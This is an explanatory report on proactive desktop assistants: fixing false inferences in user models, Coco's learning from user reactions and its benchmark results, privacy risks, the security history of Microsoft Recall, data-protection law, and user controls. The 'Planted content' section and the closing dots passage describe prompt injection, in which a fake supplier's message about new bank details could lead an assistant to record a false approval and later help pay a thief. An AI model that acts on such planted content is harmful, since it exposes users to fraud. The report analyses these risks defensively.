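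The models were tiny (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), the users were simulated, and the shopping agents learned little beyond completing a purchase. A larger model may well tolerate a few bad training examples, but it can still misread users' reactions. A model with 32 billion parameters mistook about half of the polite but unhappy reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

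### Correcting a belief and what followed from it

A false belief does more lasting damage than a badly timed panel, because the assistant keeps using it. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume that they love golf, when in fact they love their son and go there for him. Google suggests correcting this by telling Gemini "I don't like golf". According to MediaPost, Google uses the term "tunnel vision" for a related fault, in which the model relies too heavily on a personal inference where it doesn't belong.

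Telling the assistant about a wrong guess is a sensible first step, but the correction has to last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly placed it in a bathroom and said a pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next memory update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, and a later update got the room wrong again. This is a single case, but any system that lets a language model rewrite its own memory could make the same kind of mistake.

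The correction also has to reach the conclusions the assistant drew from the false belief. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 50 simulated episodes. In each episode, an assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, and stored conclusions based on them. After the researchers corrected the false facts, the assistant answered 90.7% of test questions correctly if an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% if it was removed too.

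Only about a quarter of the conclusions that had depended on the false fact were wrong, so deleting them all would discard many correct ones. Suppose the assistant believes the woman is busy on Friday because she has a deadline and a dentist's appointment. If the appointment turns out to be her husband's, she is still busy. As the assistant stored each conclusion, Chae and colleagues had a language model note which facts supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these notes recorded only about half of the dependencies, but following them still reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Following random links with the same number of errors reached only about two thirds.

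*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to plans as well as beliefs. In its example, an assistant believes that its user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a 3 p.m. review is possible, and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. She doesn't directly contradict the conclusion about the review, so an assistant that corrects only the first belief may still book it.

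For each linked pair of beliefs, StateGraph checks whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If it wouldn't, and nothing else supports it, StateGraph withdraws it. StateGraph keeps the second belief if other evidence independently supports it, and marks it as uncertain if the link is weak and there is no other support. Actions that relied on a withdrawn belief go back for replanning.

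Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves. It was better at finding the beliefs affected by a correction than their version of an earlier system, by 6.9 percentage points at one step from the correction and 26 points at three or more. It took 92 seconds per case, which is fine for overnight maintenance but far too slow to help someone who is looking at a menu.

*PACMI* (2026) applies this principle to the memory of AI agents and traces it to Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, which recorded the justification for each belief and withdrew the belief if its justification failed. Software of that kind received its justifications explicitly, whereas an assistant with a user model in ordinary language has to infer them and can get them wrong. Gumbo leaves even more to inference because it turns a thumbs-down into a sentence saying that the user disliked the suggestion,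 then gives that to GUM as another observation. GUM then has to infer which proposition, if any, was at fault.

Recovering from a wrong guess is easier if the assistant has kept the other explanations. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. If the agent stores only "the service failed", it discards the possibility that the problem was temporary and may never try again. The paper's system instead stores the competing explanations with probabilities, which it updates as evidence comes in.

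### Repairing one wrong offer

Suppose the assistant has done this for the woman with the spreadsheet. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to her wanting a chart, 0.25 to her checking an old total, and 0.15 to her looking for a file for a colleague. It then offers the chart, and she closes the panel.

People sometimes dismiss help they could have used, so say she would dismiss it 30% of the time if she wanted the chart and 90% of the time if she didn't. A minute later, she attaches last quarter's report to a message to a colleague. Say the probability of that is 90% if she was looking for it on the colleague's behalf and 5% otherwise.

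| Explanation | Before the offer | After she closes it | After she sends the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a chart | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Checking an old total | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Finding a file for a colleague | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The dismissal alone leaves a one in three chance that she wanted the chart, so deleting the belief at that point would be a mistake. The attachment settles whether she did. The assistant shouldn't offer to find the file, because she has already sent it.

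It still has to deal with what it inferred from the chart:

- "She wants last quarter's colours" had no other support, so the assistant withdraws it.
- It had started to prepare a draft chart, and it cancels the draft.
- "She is preparing the quarterly report" stays at 0.9, because the open spreadsheet and the Friday deadline support it independently.
- "She does not know how to make a chart" came partly from her pause over the Insert menu. She may have stopped there to read her colleague's message, so the assistant marks this as uncertain.

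Finally, the assistant should record that it offered a chart when she wanted a file. It can learn from this how to interpret mail searches, but it learns little about whether she likes help with charts. She may welcome the same offer that afternoon.

### How Coco learns from reactions

Coco, the desktop assistant built by Shao and colleagues, tries to use such reactions to improve its decisions about when to offer help. Its offers appear as a small pop-up with a short description and a button reading "Help me with this". Coco counts the decision to offer help as right if the user engages, and as wrong if she dismisses the pop-up or lets it disappear. It also learns from requests she makes when it hasn't offered help, since these suggest that it should have.

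An assistant that learned only from reactions to its offers would tend to make fewer offers over time. In the earlier example of a working week, 18 of 30 offers were unwanted, so 18 reactions would discourage further offers and 12 would encourage them. The assistant would learn nothing from the 8 missed opportunities, because there was no offer to react to. As it made fewer offers, it would also get fewer reactions that might correct it.

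Coco therefore reviews its record for missed opportunities to help. The model that watches the screen searches its earlier notes for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool. It needs at least three separate observations as evidence and ignores minor incidents such as a typo. It then finds the earliest moment when Coco stayed silent although the need was already apparent, and relabels that decision as a mistake. Its instructions require the reason for speaking to come from what Coco could observe at the time, not from hindsight.

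This is a sensible way to avoid silence, but it finds needs that people don't always want help with. If the woman makes three similar charts by hand, Coco may conclude that it should have offered to make them, even though she may enjoy doing it herself. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only potential opportunities, and they rely on her reactions to later offers to correct the mistakes.

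The search instructions prohibit inferring a preference from silence alone, but Coco records a rejection when a pop-up times out. This seems risky because the user could have been on the phone or out of the room.

When Coco labels an offer as wrong, it also rewrites its notes on what the user was doing and what she wanted, treating the new label as authoritative. According to the prompt, the revised text may go into long-term memory. Suppose Coco had correctly noted that she was stuck, but she missed the offer because her phone rang. The revision could remove the statement that she was stuck, turning a timing error into a false record of her situation. It would be safer to keep the original note and store the correction next to it.

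Coco can use the corrected examples in two ways. The first is to revise its prompt, which contains a list of up to 50 rules about the user. Coco takes eight examples at a time and uses the current rules to predict whether the user wanted help. A model compares the wrong predictions with one or two right ones from around the same time and proposes general lessons. It then adds, rewrites or deletes rules.

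The second is light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Fine-tuning can pick up patterns that are hard to put into words, but a developer can't find and delete a bad rule in the weights the way they could delete "stay silent when she opens the Insert menu" from the prompt.

### OSWorld-Persona

Shao and colleagues tested both methods on OSWorld-Persona, their set of 108 recorded computer tasks with simulated users. They wrote four personas, from someone who wants to hand over all repetitive work to someone who prefers to learn and wants help mainly when stuck. An AI model, Kimi-K2.6, read each persona's description and decided at each moment whether that person would want help. The macro F1 score is the average of the four personas' F1 scores.

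| Model and its better method | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt revision | 0.19 → 0.48 | 42% → 48% | 17% → 49% | 5% → 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, prompt revision | 0.18 → 0.43 | 39% → 57% | 19% → 38% | 9% → 13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, fine-tuning | 0.12 → 0.35 | 41% → 49% | 8% → 32% | 4% → 22% |

Learning from examples worked better than giving the model the persona's description, which raised the smaller Qwen model's score only to 0.39. But most of the improvement came from speaking more often. Precision stayed near one half, so about half of the offers were still unwanted. Shao and colleagues call the false-alarm rate after learning "slightly higher", but it rose from 5% to 25%.

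The results look even weaker when broken down by persona. The last column below gives the F1 score of an assistant that always offers help, calculated from the number of test moments at which each persona wanted it. The other scores are for the smaller Qwen model with prompt revision.

| Persona | Share of moments when help was wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if it always offered help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
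| Eager, hands-on | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Automation first | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reserved, wants drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Learning-oriented | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Almost all of the gain came from the two personas who wanted a lot of help. Coco did no better than constant offers for three of the four personas. Its higher average came from the fourth, the learning-oriented persona, for whom learning made no difference. That persona wanted help at only 10 of 285 test moments, so the score is very uncertain. The other two models averaged 0.43 and 0.35, both lower than constant offers.

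F1 doesn't count correct decisions to stay silent, so this comparison is a bit harsh. Averaged over the personas, the smaller Qwen model made the right decision at 78% of moments after learning, up from 65% before. Always offering help would have been right at 35% of moments, and always staying silent at 65%. Coco therefore learned something about when to speak, but the gain of 13 percentage points describes its improvement better than the score that more than doubled.

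Another weakness is that the labels are Kimi-K2.6's guesses about how an imaginary person would feel. The researchers kept only the labels it repeated in two further runs, which probably removed many of the difficult cases. People checked the moments labelled as needing help, but not those labelled as needing silence. The models also trained on the correct answer for every moment, whereas a real assistant has to work with pop-ups that time out and people who are too busy to press a button. OSWorld-Persona doesn't test whether a model can learn under those conditions.

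### A week with ten people

The week-long trial did test it, with ten people using Coco in their everyday work. The smaller Qwen model ran on a graphics card and learned by prompt revision. Shao and colleagues counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. By this measure, the average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten people received no suggestion that counted as helpful on the first day, but all six received at least one later in the week.

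The process worked especially well for one participant. Coco suggested making quiz questions while she was learning new material. She liked the idea and kept using it, and over the following days Coco got better at judging when to suggest it. One of the researchers also looked at the rules Coco had learned on the researcher's own computer. By day 2, Coco treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help might be welcome. By day 5, it had learned to help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but to stay silent when they were scrolling through the document to check it.

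The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from Coco's learning. Coco's memory filled up during the week, which could have improved its offers even if its rules had never changed. The users may also have learned which offers were worth opening, or started pressing the thumbs-up button more readily.

The score can even rise without any change in Coco's offers. Suppose a user gives 4 offers a thumbs-up on Monday, leaves 6 unopened and makes 10 requests of her own. Her F1 score is 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 6 + 10) = 0.33. On Friday, the offers and her reactions stay the same, but she has lost interest in Coco and makes only 2 requests, so her score rises to 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 6 + 2) = 0.50. Shao and colleagues note that they may have undercounted missed opportunities, because people can want help without asking for it.

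A better trial would give some participants a version that keeps its memory but never updates its rules, without telling anyone which version they have. It should also last longer than a week. Kongsilp's shopping agents that learned only from clear verdicts seemed to work well after two weeks but had lost most of their gains by day 60.

### Habits that don't last

Someone's behaviour in one week can be a poor guide to the next. Shao and colleagues warn that continual learning may overfit to passing behaviour or reinforce bad habits. The woman might accept 24 of 40 chart offers over three months, then dismiss all 10 in the week the report is due. An assistant that weighs every reaction equally would calculate her acceptance rate as 24 of 50, or 48%, while one that considers only the last ten would calculate it as zero and stop offering.

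Neither is right, because she still likes help with charts, but not during a deadline week. The rule therefore needs a condition ("no chart offers in the last three days before a report is due"), and the assistant should be slow to adopt even that after a single deadline. It could first apply the rule provisionally, with an expiry date, and make it permanent only if she reacts the same way next quarter. It could also test each new rule on older examples before using it. A rule against all chart offers would fail that test because she accepted 24 of them.

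Learning mostly from one kind of task can make an agent worse at others, even when every lesson is correct. In Kongsilp's customer service test, some agents learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded, and about three quarters of those were about airline bookings. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. There were only three runs, so this result is tentative. But an assistant's lessons will be at least as uneven, since it gets the most reactions to whatever its user is doing that month. If the woman spends October on charts and November on travel, fine-tuning on November's reactions could make the assistant worse at charts just before the next report is due. The usual precaution is to mix older examples from each kind of work into every update, though Kongsilp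 didn't test whether this would have helped.

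## Protecting the record and the people in it

An assistant can only mix old examples into its training if it keeps them, and some of Coco's are screenshots of its user's work. Suppose a colleague writes to the woman with the quarterly report: "I'm having surgery on Thursday. Can you send me last quarter's file before then?" The assistant captures the screen, and the news of the surgery soon exists in several forms:

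| What the assistant holds | Example | If she deletes the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The message and everything around it | Gone |
| Transcription | "User reads a message about a colleague's surgery" | Stays unless the software removes it too |
| Proposition | "User's colleague will be on medical leave" | Stays, without its evidence |
| Later conclusion | "User's team is short-staffed this month" | Stays, and may have other support |
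| Fine-tuned weights | A tendency to offer help when this colleague writes | Stays, and nobody can find it to remove it |
| Copy sent to a cloud model | A request that mentions the leave | Out of her reach |

Deleting only the screenshot can make things worse, because she can no longer check the proposition against it. The software should follow the links from each observation to everything it inferred from that observation. In tests by Chae and colleagues, links of this kind led to at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair. That is good enough for correcting mistakes but not for deletion, because the conclusions it misses could include the one she most wanted to delete.

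Screenshots and inferences are sensitive in different ways. A screenshot can contain a bank balance that has nothing to do with any goal, while an inferred proposition can contain something that never appeared on the screen. In the five-person trial of Gumbo, Shaikh and colleagues report that participants confirmed propositions such as "P4 is unhappy with their job" and one about stress from unread email. An employer could read the proposition about P4 in a second, but might search months of screenshots without noticing that P4 was unhappy.

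| Who might misuse it | The raw record | The inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Passwords, account numbers, confidential files | Whom she trusts and what worries her, for writing a convincing fake message |
| Provider | Private material for training its models | A profile for keeping her on the product |
| Advertiser | Products she has looked at | What she will soon need, and when she is easiest to persuade |
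| Employer | What she did minute by minute | "Unhappy with her job", "slow with formulas" |
| Someone at home | Messages, searches, purchases | A summary of her private plans |

Encryption does little against the last of these people, who may know her PIN or sit down at the computer while it is unlocked.

### GUM's privacy filter

GUM has a filter, called Audit, that is meant to stop sensitive observations before they become propositions. It relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

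When a new observation arrives, GUM retrieves related propositions about the user, and a language model answers five questions:

1. Is the user disclosing any new information?
2. What type of data is it?
3. Who is it mainly about?
4. Who is the recipient?
5. Should this data go to the model?

In the GUM paper's example, a professor types a banking password. GUM has already inferred that he is careful with login details and discusses money only with his wife. Because the observation would go to an AI model rather than to her, GUM blocks it.

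Shaikh and colleagues tested the filter in their email study by asking the 18 participants to skip any proposition that violated their privacy preferences. The participants skipped 7 of 180, about 4%. No proposition contained a credit card number, phone number or address word for word. But the study didn't test GUM without the filter, so it can't show how much the filter contributed. Two participants made five of the seven skips, which suggests that the filter works well for most users but badly for a few. One of the two was surprised to see friends named.

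One weakness of the filter is that a model has to read a password to decide that GUM shouldn't have it, so the filter limits what GUM infers and stores but not what the model reads. Another is that the filter learns the user's norms from their behaviour. One Gumbo participant found that it had treated a sensitive topic as fine to save because they had discussed it with other people. The participant thought GUM's standards should be stricter than a person's behaviour implies, and that users should be able to audit the filter.

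The third weakness concerns other people. Nissenbaum's theory also considers who is sending the information and on what terms, such as in confidence, but GUM's questions leave out both. The colleague told one person about his surgery, and her user model doesn't record his wishes about who else should know.

### Planted content

Three of the seven flagged propositions came from the participant whose GUM had mistaken a phishing email for evidence of their interests. Nobody had aimed that email at GUM, but Shaikh and colleagues point out that an attacker could write messages to target it.

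Prompt injection, in which text from outside changes what an AI model does, is more serious in a user model than in a single chat because a false proposition can persist for months and affects every application that consults the user model. Suppose a fake supplier writes, "Thank you for approving our new bank details." If the assistant stores "User has approved the new bank details", it may later help the user pay a thief.

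Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, and filtering incoming content much as mail programs filter spam. Both would help, but a careful attacker would write something that seems in character. Developers should therefore also record where each piece of evidence came from. An incoming message can support "User received a message about new bank details", but only something the user wrote or did should support "User approved them". Even then, the assistant should check with the user before moving money, however confident it is.

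### Microsoft Recall

The best-documented attempt to secure a record like this is in Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the screenshots in ordinary language. Recall doesn't offer help unprompted, but an assistant that monitored the screen would have to protect the same kind of data.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with a chip for running AI. The company promised to store and analyse Recall's screenshots only on the user's machine. But according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, a news report from that June, an intruder without administrator rights could read the stored data of any user on a PC, and Recall did little or nothing to hide sensitive information.

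Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) set out the first changes. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and opening it would require Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft also encrypted the search index. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it postponed the general release and limited Recall to volunteer testers.

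That September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesign. Recall now protects the pictures and the encryption keys with an enclave, an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows and even from administrators. To search, the user first signs in with Windows Hello. The enclave then decrypts the data required for the search and returns only the results, and the user's permission expires after a time. Microsoft protects the numerical index that Recall builds from the pictures the same way, because the index can also reveal private information. A filter, on by default, is meant to keep out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers.

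Testers received the new version in November 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft launches Recall to Windows 11 general availability* (2025) reports that the general release followed in April 2025. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's security office still urged its administrators to disable Recall, citing "substantial and unacceptable" challenges to security, legality and privacy.

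Later tests found two kinds of gap. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes an August 2025 trial of the filter by The Register, a technology news site. Recall left out a bank's account and routing numbers but saved the screens showing the balance and deposits. A filter that looks for certain kinds of number will often miss a balance, since it looks like any other sum of money. GUM's questions about context might prevent this mistake, though nobody has compared the two filters.

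The second gap was more serious. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher who wrote a tool to extract data from the 2024 version of Recall, published a new one in April 2026. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* notes that he called the security around the database "rock solid". But after the user signs in, Recall passes data to another part of Windows that lacks the same protection. Malicious software already running under the user's account can take the data from there without administrator rights. The BL:UF reports that Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, confirmed this and that no antivirus alert appeared.

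Hagenah had reported the weakness to Microsoft in March, and Microsoft closed the case before he published the tool. Microsoft said the access was "consistent with intended protections". This is reasonable in a narrow sense, because Windows generally lets programs running under someone's account see what that person can see. But Microsoft had written in its 2024 document that the redesign restricted malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in. Hagenah's tool does much the same thing, so a user who relied on that description would have expected more protection than the redesign provided.

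Recall remains available, but GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. In January, Windows Central's *You won* had cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered the current version a failure and was looking for ways to develop the idea. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes Context Vault, an app that Microsoft was testing by October and that stores only what the user chooses to save. Microsoft hasn't announced the app, and there is no evidence that it will replace Recall.

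Context Vault would keep much less about the woman, but it would be nearly useless for inferring her goals, because people don't save moments such as a pause over the Insert menu. It might also send a larger share of what it keeps to other companies, since the test version can use cloud models and could let outside AI tools, such as Claude, read the saved material. OpenAI has moved towards continuous recording instead. Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity through its Computer History feature, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*.

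### What on-device processing protects

Running the model on the user's own machine protects the recordings best against the provider. A company that never receives them can't train on them, sell them, or lose them in a breach. An intruder also has to attack each computer separately, whereas one break-in at a provider could expose millions of people. Local models are now fast enough on some machines to make this a realistic choice.

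But Recall processes data on the device, and every attack described above took place there. On-device processing doesn't protect the woman from malicious software, a relative who knows her PIN, or an employer that controls the computer. It also leaves her with an archive to erase before she sells the laptop.

Data can also leave the machine when the assistant helps with a task. Coco keeps raw screenshots local, but to help the user, it passes its recent notes and relevant propositions to a separate agent. Shao and colleagues let this agent search the rest of Coco's memory and choose what to retrieve. If the agent runs on a cloud model, Coco's inferences leave the machine even though the screenshots don't, and the inferences may reveal more.

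Gumbo sends less because it calls a cloud model only to search the web or run code, and these tools are off until the user turns them on. Even so, a search for "cheap suit rentals in Chicago" reveals where someone is going and that they are on a tight budget. The better approach is to have local software decide what each task requires. To draw the woman's chart, a cloud model needs only two columns of figures and last quarter's colours, so the local software can leave out any mention of her colleague's surgery.

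Buyers should also check whether a "local" assistant runs its models on their own device. Shaikh and colleagues designed GUM to run eventually on people's own devices, but in their studies the models ran on servers that the research team controlled. Participants therefore had to trust the researchers as well as the software. One told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

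### Other people's messages and voices

The woman can decide whether to use an assistant, but her colleague has no say and may not know she has one. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect his messages from the assistant. It scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, but the message has to be readable on her screen, where the assistant can read it too.

CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, a November 2026 commentary, argues that AI agents have moved the fight over privacy from the network to the device. It cites Google's July 2025 decision to give its Gemini assistant access to WhatsApp on Android by default, which many users learned about only from an email. It also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, who warned in October of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent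 application developer".

A recipient could always copy a message or show it to a friend, but she would have to choose to do it, usually for one message at a time. An assistant copies everything, including messages she barely glances at. It can also keep information from disappearing messages. If the colleague sets his messages to vanish after a day, the app will delete them from both phones, but "User's colleague will be on medical leave" can stay in her user model for years.

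App makers can partly protect their content from Recall. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall doesn't store material with digital rights management, the copy protection used for films. In 2025 Signal began marking its Windows app as protected this way, which blocks Recall's screenshots but can also interfere with screen readers used by blind people. A message's recipient can turn the protection off without the sender knowing. Whittaker wants operating systems to give app developers a proper setting to control whether AI can access their data.

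An assistant's developer can do more, because the assistant rarely needs facts about other people to infer its user's goal. For the message about the surgery, "A colleague needs last quarter's file by Thursday" is enough. The software could drop the reason before storing anything, and delete what it keeps about the colleague once the woman has sent the file. Other people's voices are harder to leave out, because a microphone picks up everyone in the room, including people who have never exchanged a message with the user. The microphone should be off unless the people present have agreed.

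### The law in the EU and the US

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to what people do purely for personal or household purposes. It mostly doesn't cover someone who uses a local assistant to plan a holiday, even if friends' messages end up in the record. But the exemption doesn't extend to a company that processes the data on its servers, or to a report the woman writes for her employer. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly. In 2014 it held that using a home security camera that filmed part of the street was not a purely household activity.

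Where the GDPR applies, it covers inferences as well as recordings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam are the candidate's personal data. In 2022 it ruled that information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts gets the stricter protection for sensitive data. The inference "User's colleague will be on medical leave" would therefore probably count as health data. A company relying on consent to process it would need the colleague's explicit consent, which the user can't give for him. The right to erasure also covers inferences, so deleting only the screenshot would not be enough.

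The US has no general federal privacy law, though many states have their own. California's law treats the inferences in a consumer profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see them. But the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so a Californian may be able to read what a company has inferred about her without being able to make the company delete it.

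Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, limits the power of the largest technology companies. To comply with it, Microsoft lets Recall users in Europe export their pictures to other apps and websites, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft plans to revamp Recall in Windows 11 with these new features*. The export can run continuously, with a reminder every 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Use a screen reader to export Recall snapshots in Windows*. This lets people take their history to a rival product, but the enclave doesn't protect the exported copies.

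US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and the user can be that participant. California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. Rules vary across the EU, and in Germany it is a crime to record someone's private speech without permission. The same microphone feature could be legal in Texas and illegal in Los Angeles or Berlin. Written messages are usually less of a problem under these laws because the user is the intended recipient and the message has already arrived.

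Where the software runs can also matter. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed in 2025 over AI that listened to customer service calls. At that early stage, the court found it enough that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A provider that never receives the audio would have a much stronger defense against such a claim.

European employers can seldom rely on workers' consent to monitoring, because people can't easily refuse their boss. They need another legal basis, and the monitoring has to be proportionate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It found that the national courts had failed to check whether he had been properly warned. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring,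 which included regular screenshots and software that counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as idleness. The authority pointed out that employees might have been in meetings or on the phone. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated every pause as a sign that the user was stuck.

American employers have much more freedom to monitor their own computers, although New York, Connecticut and Delaware require them to notify staff. Recall's rules are stricter than most of these laws. Recall is unavailable by default on computers managed by an organization, and Microsoft's *Manage Recall* states that administrators can allow it but can't start saving screenshots without the employee's consent. Employers could still install other software to take screenshots.

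Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this includes how someone types but not what they write. The ban would therefore cover an employer's assistant that inferred the woman's stress from her typing rhythm, but not one that inferred it from the content of her emails, though the GDPR would still apply.

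## Keeping the user in control

The law restricts what a provider or an employer may do with a record of someone's activity, but it won't stop an assistant from misreading a pause or emailing the wrong file. For that, the user needs controls in the assistant itself. The woman with the quarterly report would meet nine of them, roughly in this order:

| Control | What can go wrong without it | How to test it |
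|---|---|---|
| Informed opt-in | Recording starts before she knows what it involves | After setup, ask her what the assistant records, where the data goes and how to stop it |
| Choice of sources | The assistant collects far more than it needs | Switch off one source at a time and count the useful offers that disappear |
| Visible sign of recording | She forgets about it, or doesn't notice that it has restarted | At random moments, ask her whether it is recording |
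| Pause | It records a private call | Display a made-up phrase during a pause, then search everything it stored |
| Exclusions | Her bank balance ends up in the record | Do the same in an excluded program |
| Readable, editable user model | A false belief affects offers for months | Edit a belief, replay the same hour of activity and compare the offers |
| Log linking each offer to its evidence | She can't tell why an offer appeared | Remove the listed evidence and see whether the offer disappears |
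| Approval before action | A wrong guess turns into a sent email | With her agreement, slip in requests with the wrong recipient and count how many she refuses |
| Full reset | Deleted facts keep affecting offers | Compare the reset assistant with a new one |

### Switching recording on and off

ChatGPT's Computer History feature has several of these controls. It is off by default, and users choose which apps and websites to include. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says the feature takes no screenshots or audio and ignores private browsing. An earlier preview, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, did use context from the screen. OpenAI warned people before they enabled the preview that it increased the risk of prompt injection.

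Users who turn on a feature that is off by default may not understand what they are agreeing to. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users about the permission screens that appeared when they installed apps. Only 17% paid attention to these screens, and 3% could correctly answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. An assistant that infers goals is harder to explain than a phone app because its most sensitive output, the inferences, doesn't exist yet when the user agrees. It would be better for the assistant to record for an hour, show the user what it inferred, and ask for consent again.

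A developer can measure how much each data source helps before deciding whether to turn it on by default. If an assistant makes 40 useful offers in a month with the microphone on and 39 without it, the microphone should be off by default.

The recording icon has to be accurate even when something else fails. A tester should crash the capture software, restart it, close the laptop and wake it up again, checking each time that the icon matches what the software is doing. A colleague chatting with the user can't see the icon, so it doesn't alert them to the recording.

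OpenAI advises users to pause Computer History during sensitive work, which helps only if they can anticipate when something sensitive will appear. The colleague's message about his surgery arrived while the woman was making a chart, so a button to delete the last ten minutes would have been more useful than a pause. A pause may also stop less activity than she assumes. Shao and colleagues explain that Coco, for example, can use a pause to train on what it has already recorded.

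Excluded content tends to leak through indirect routes. If a user excludes her mail program, a message can still appear in a notification or in another program's preview, so a tester has to try all of these. The test also needs many attempts. If nothing leaks in n independent attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 attempts without a leak, the rate could therefore still be 3%, which would mean about eight leaks a year for someone who opens her bank's website five times a week. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak.

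### Reading what the assistant has inferred

Shaikh and colleagues' GUM lets users directly edit or delete its propositions and add their own. Other applications can't change the propositions without the user's permission.

ChatGPT has a summary page that sorts what it remembers into categories such as work and hobbies. The Decoder reports that users can change an entry with "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". But OpenAI acknowledges that the page may not show everything, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. ChatGPT infers some of what it remembers, so the missing entries could include things the user never said and would want to correct.

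"Don't mention this again" is also ambiguous. If the woman chooses it for "User is slow with formulas", ChatGPT might forget the belief, or it might stop mentioning it but keep giving her simpler suggestions. Replaying the same hour of activity before and after she chooses it would show which happened.

A log of the evidence behind each offer can be incomplete in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "memory sources" control shows users some of the context behind a personalized answer. A log might list last quarter's report as the reason for a chart offer to a user, when the assistant made the offer mainly because it had inferred that she struggles with charts. She could delete the report from the assistant's memory and still get the offers. A tester can catch this by removing the listed evidence and running the assistant again. If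 the assistant still makes the offer, the tester should remove the other evidence piece by piece until it stops, since sometimes either of two independent reasons is enough to prompt the offer.

A record that is easy for the user to read can be easy for others to read too. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* describes the Computer History record as a set of text files that any app on the Mac, or anyone at the keyboard, can open. Kaspersky sells security software and benefits from such warnings, but this one is easy to check. The plain files do let the woman see what ChatGPT wrote down without relying on a settings page. Encrypting them and requiring her fingerprint to view them would keep most of that benefit at less risk.

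### Approvals in dots and Grok Bot

OpenAI's dots can send messages and buy things, so acting on a wrong guess can do more damage than showing an unwanted panel. OpenAI limits them in three main ways.

The first is the read-only limit on what a dot does between conversations. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that OpenAI calls this background work proactive research. Reynar quotes OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

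Read-only tools stop background research from sending or deleting anything, but they don't limit what a dot can learn. While looking for last quarter's report, it could read about a colleague's surgery. It could also read a message from a fake supplier giving new bank details, then use those details days later, when it has permission to act. To test whether the tools are actually read-only, a developer could fill a spare account with items that call for action, such as an unanswered invitation, and leave the dot running overnight. Nothing should have changed by morning, including which messages are marked as read.

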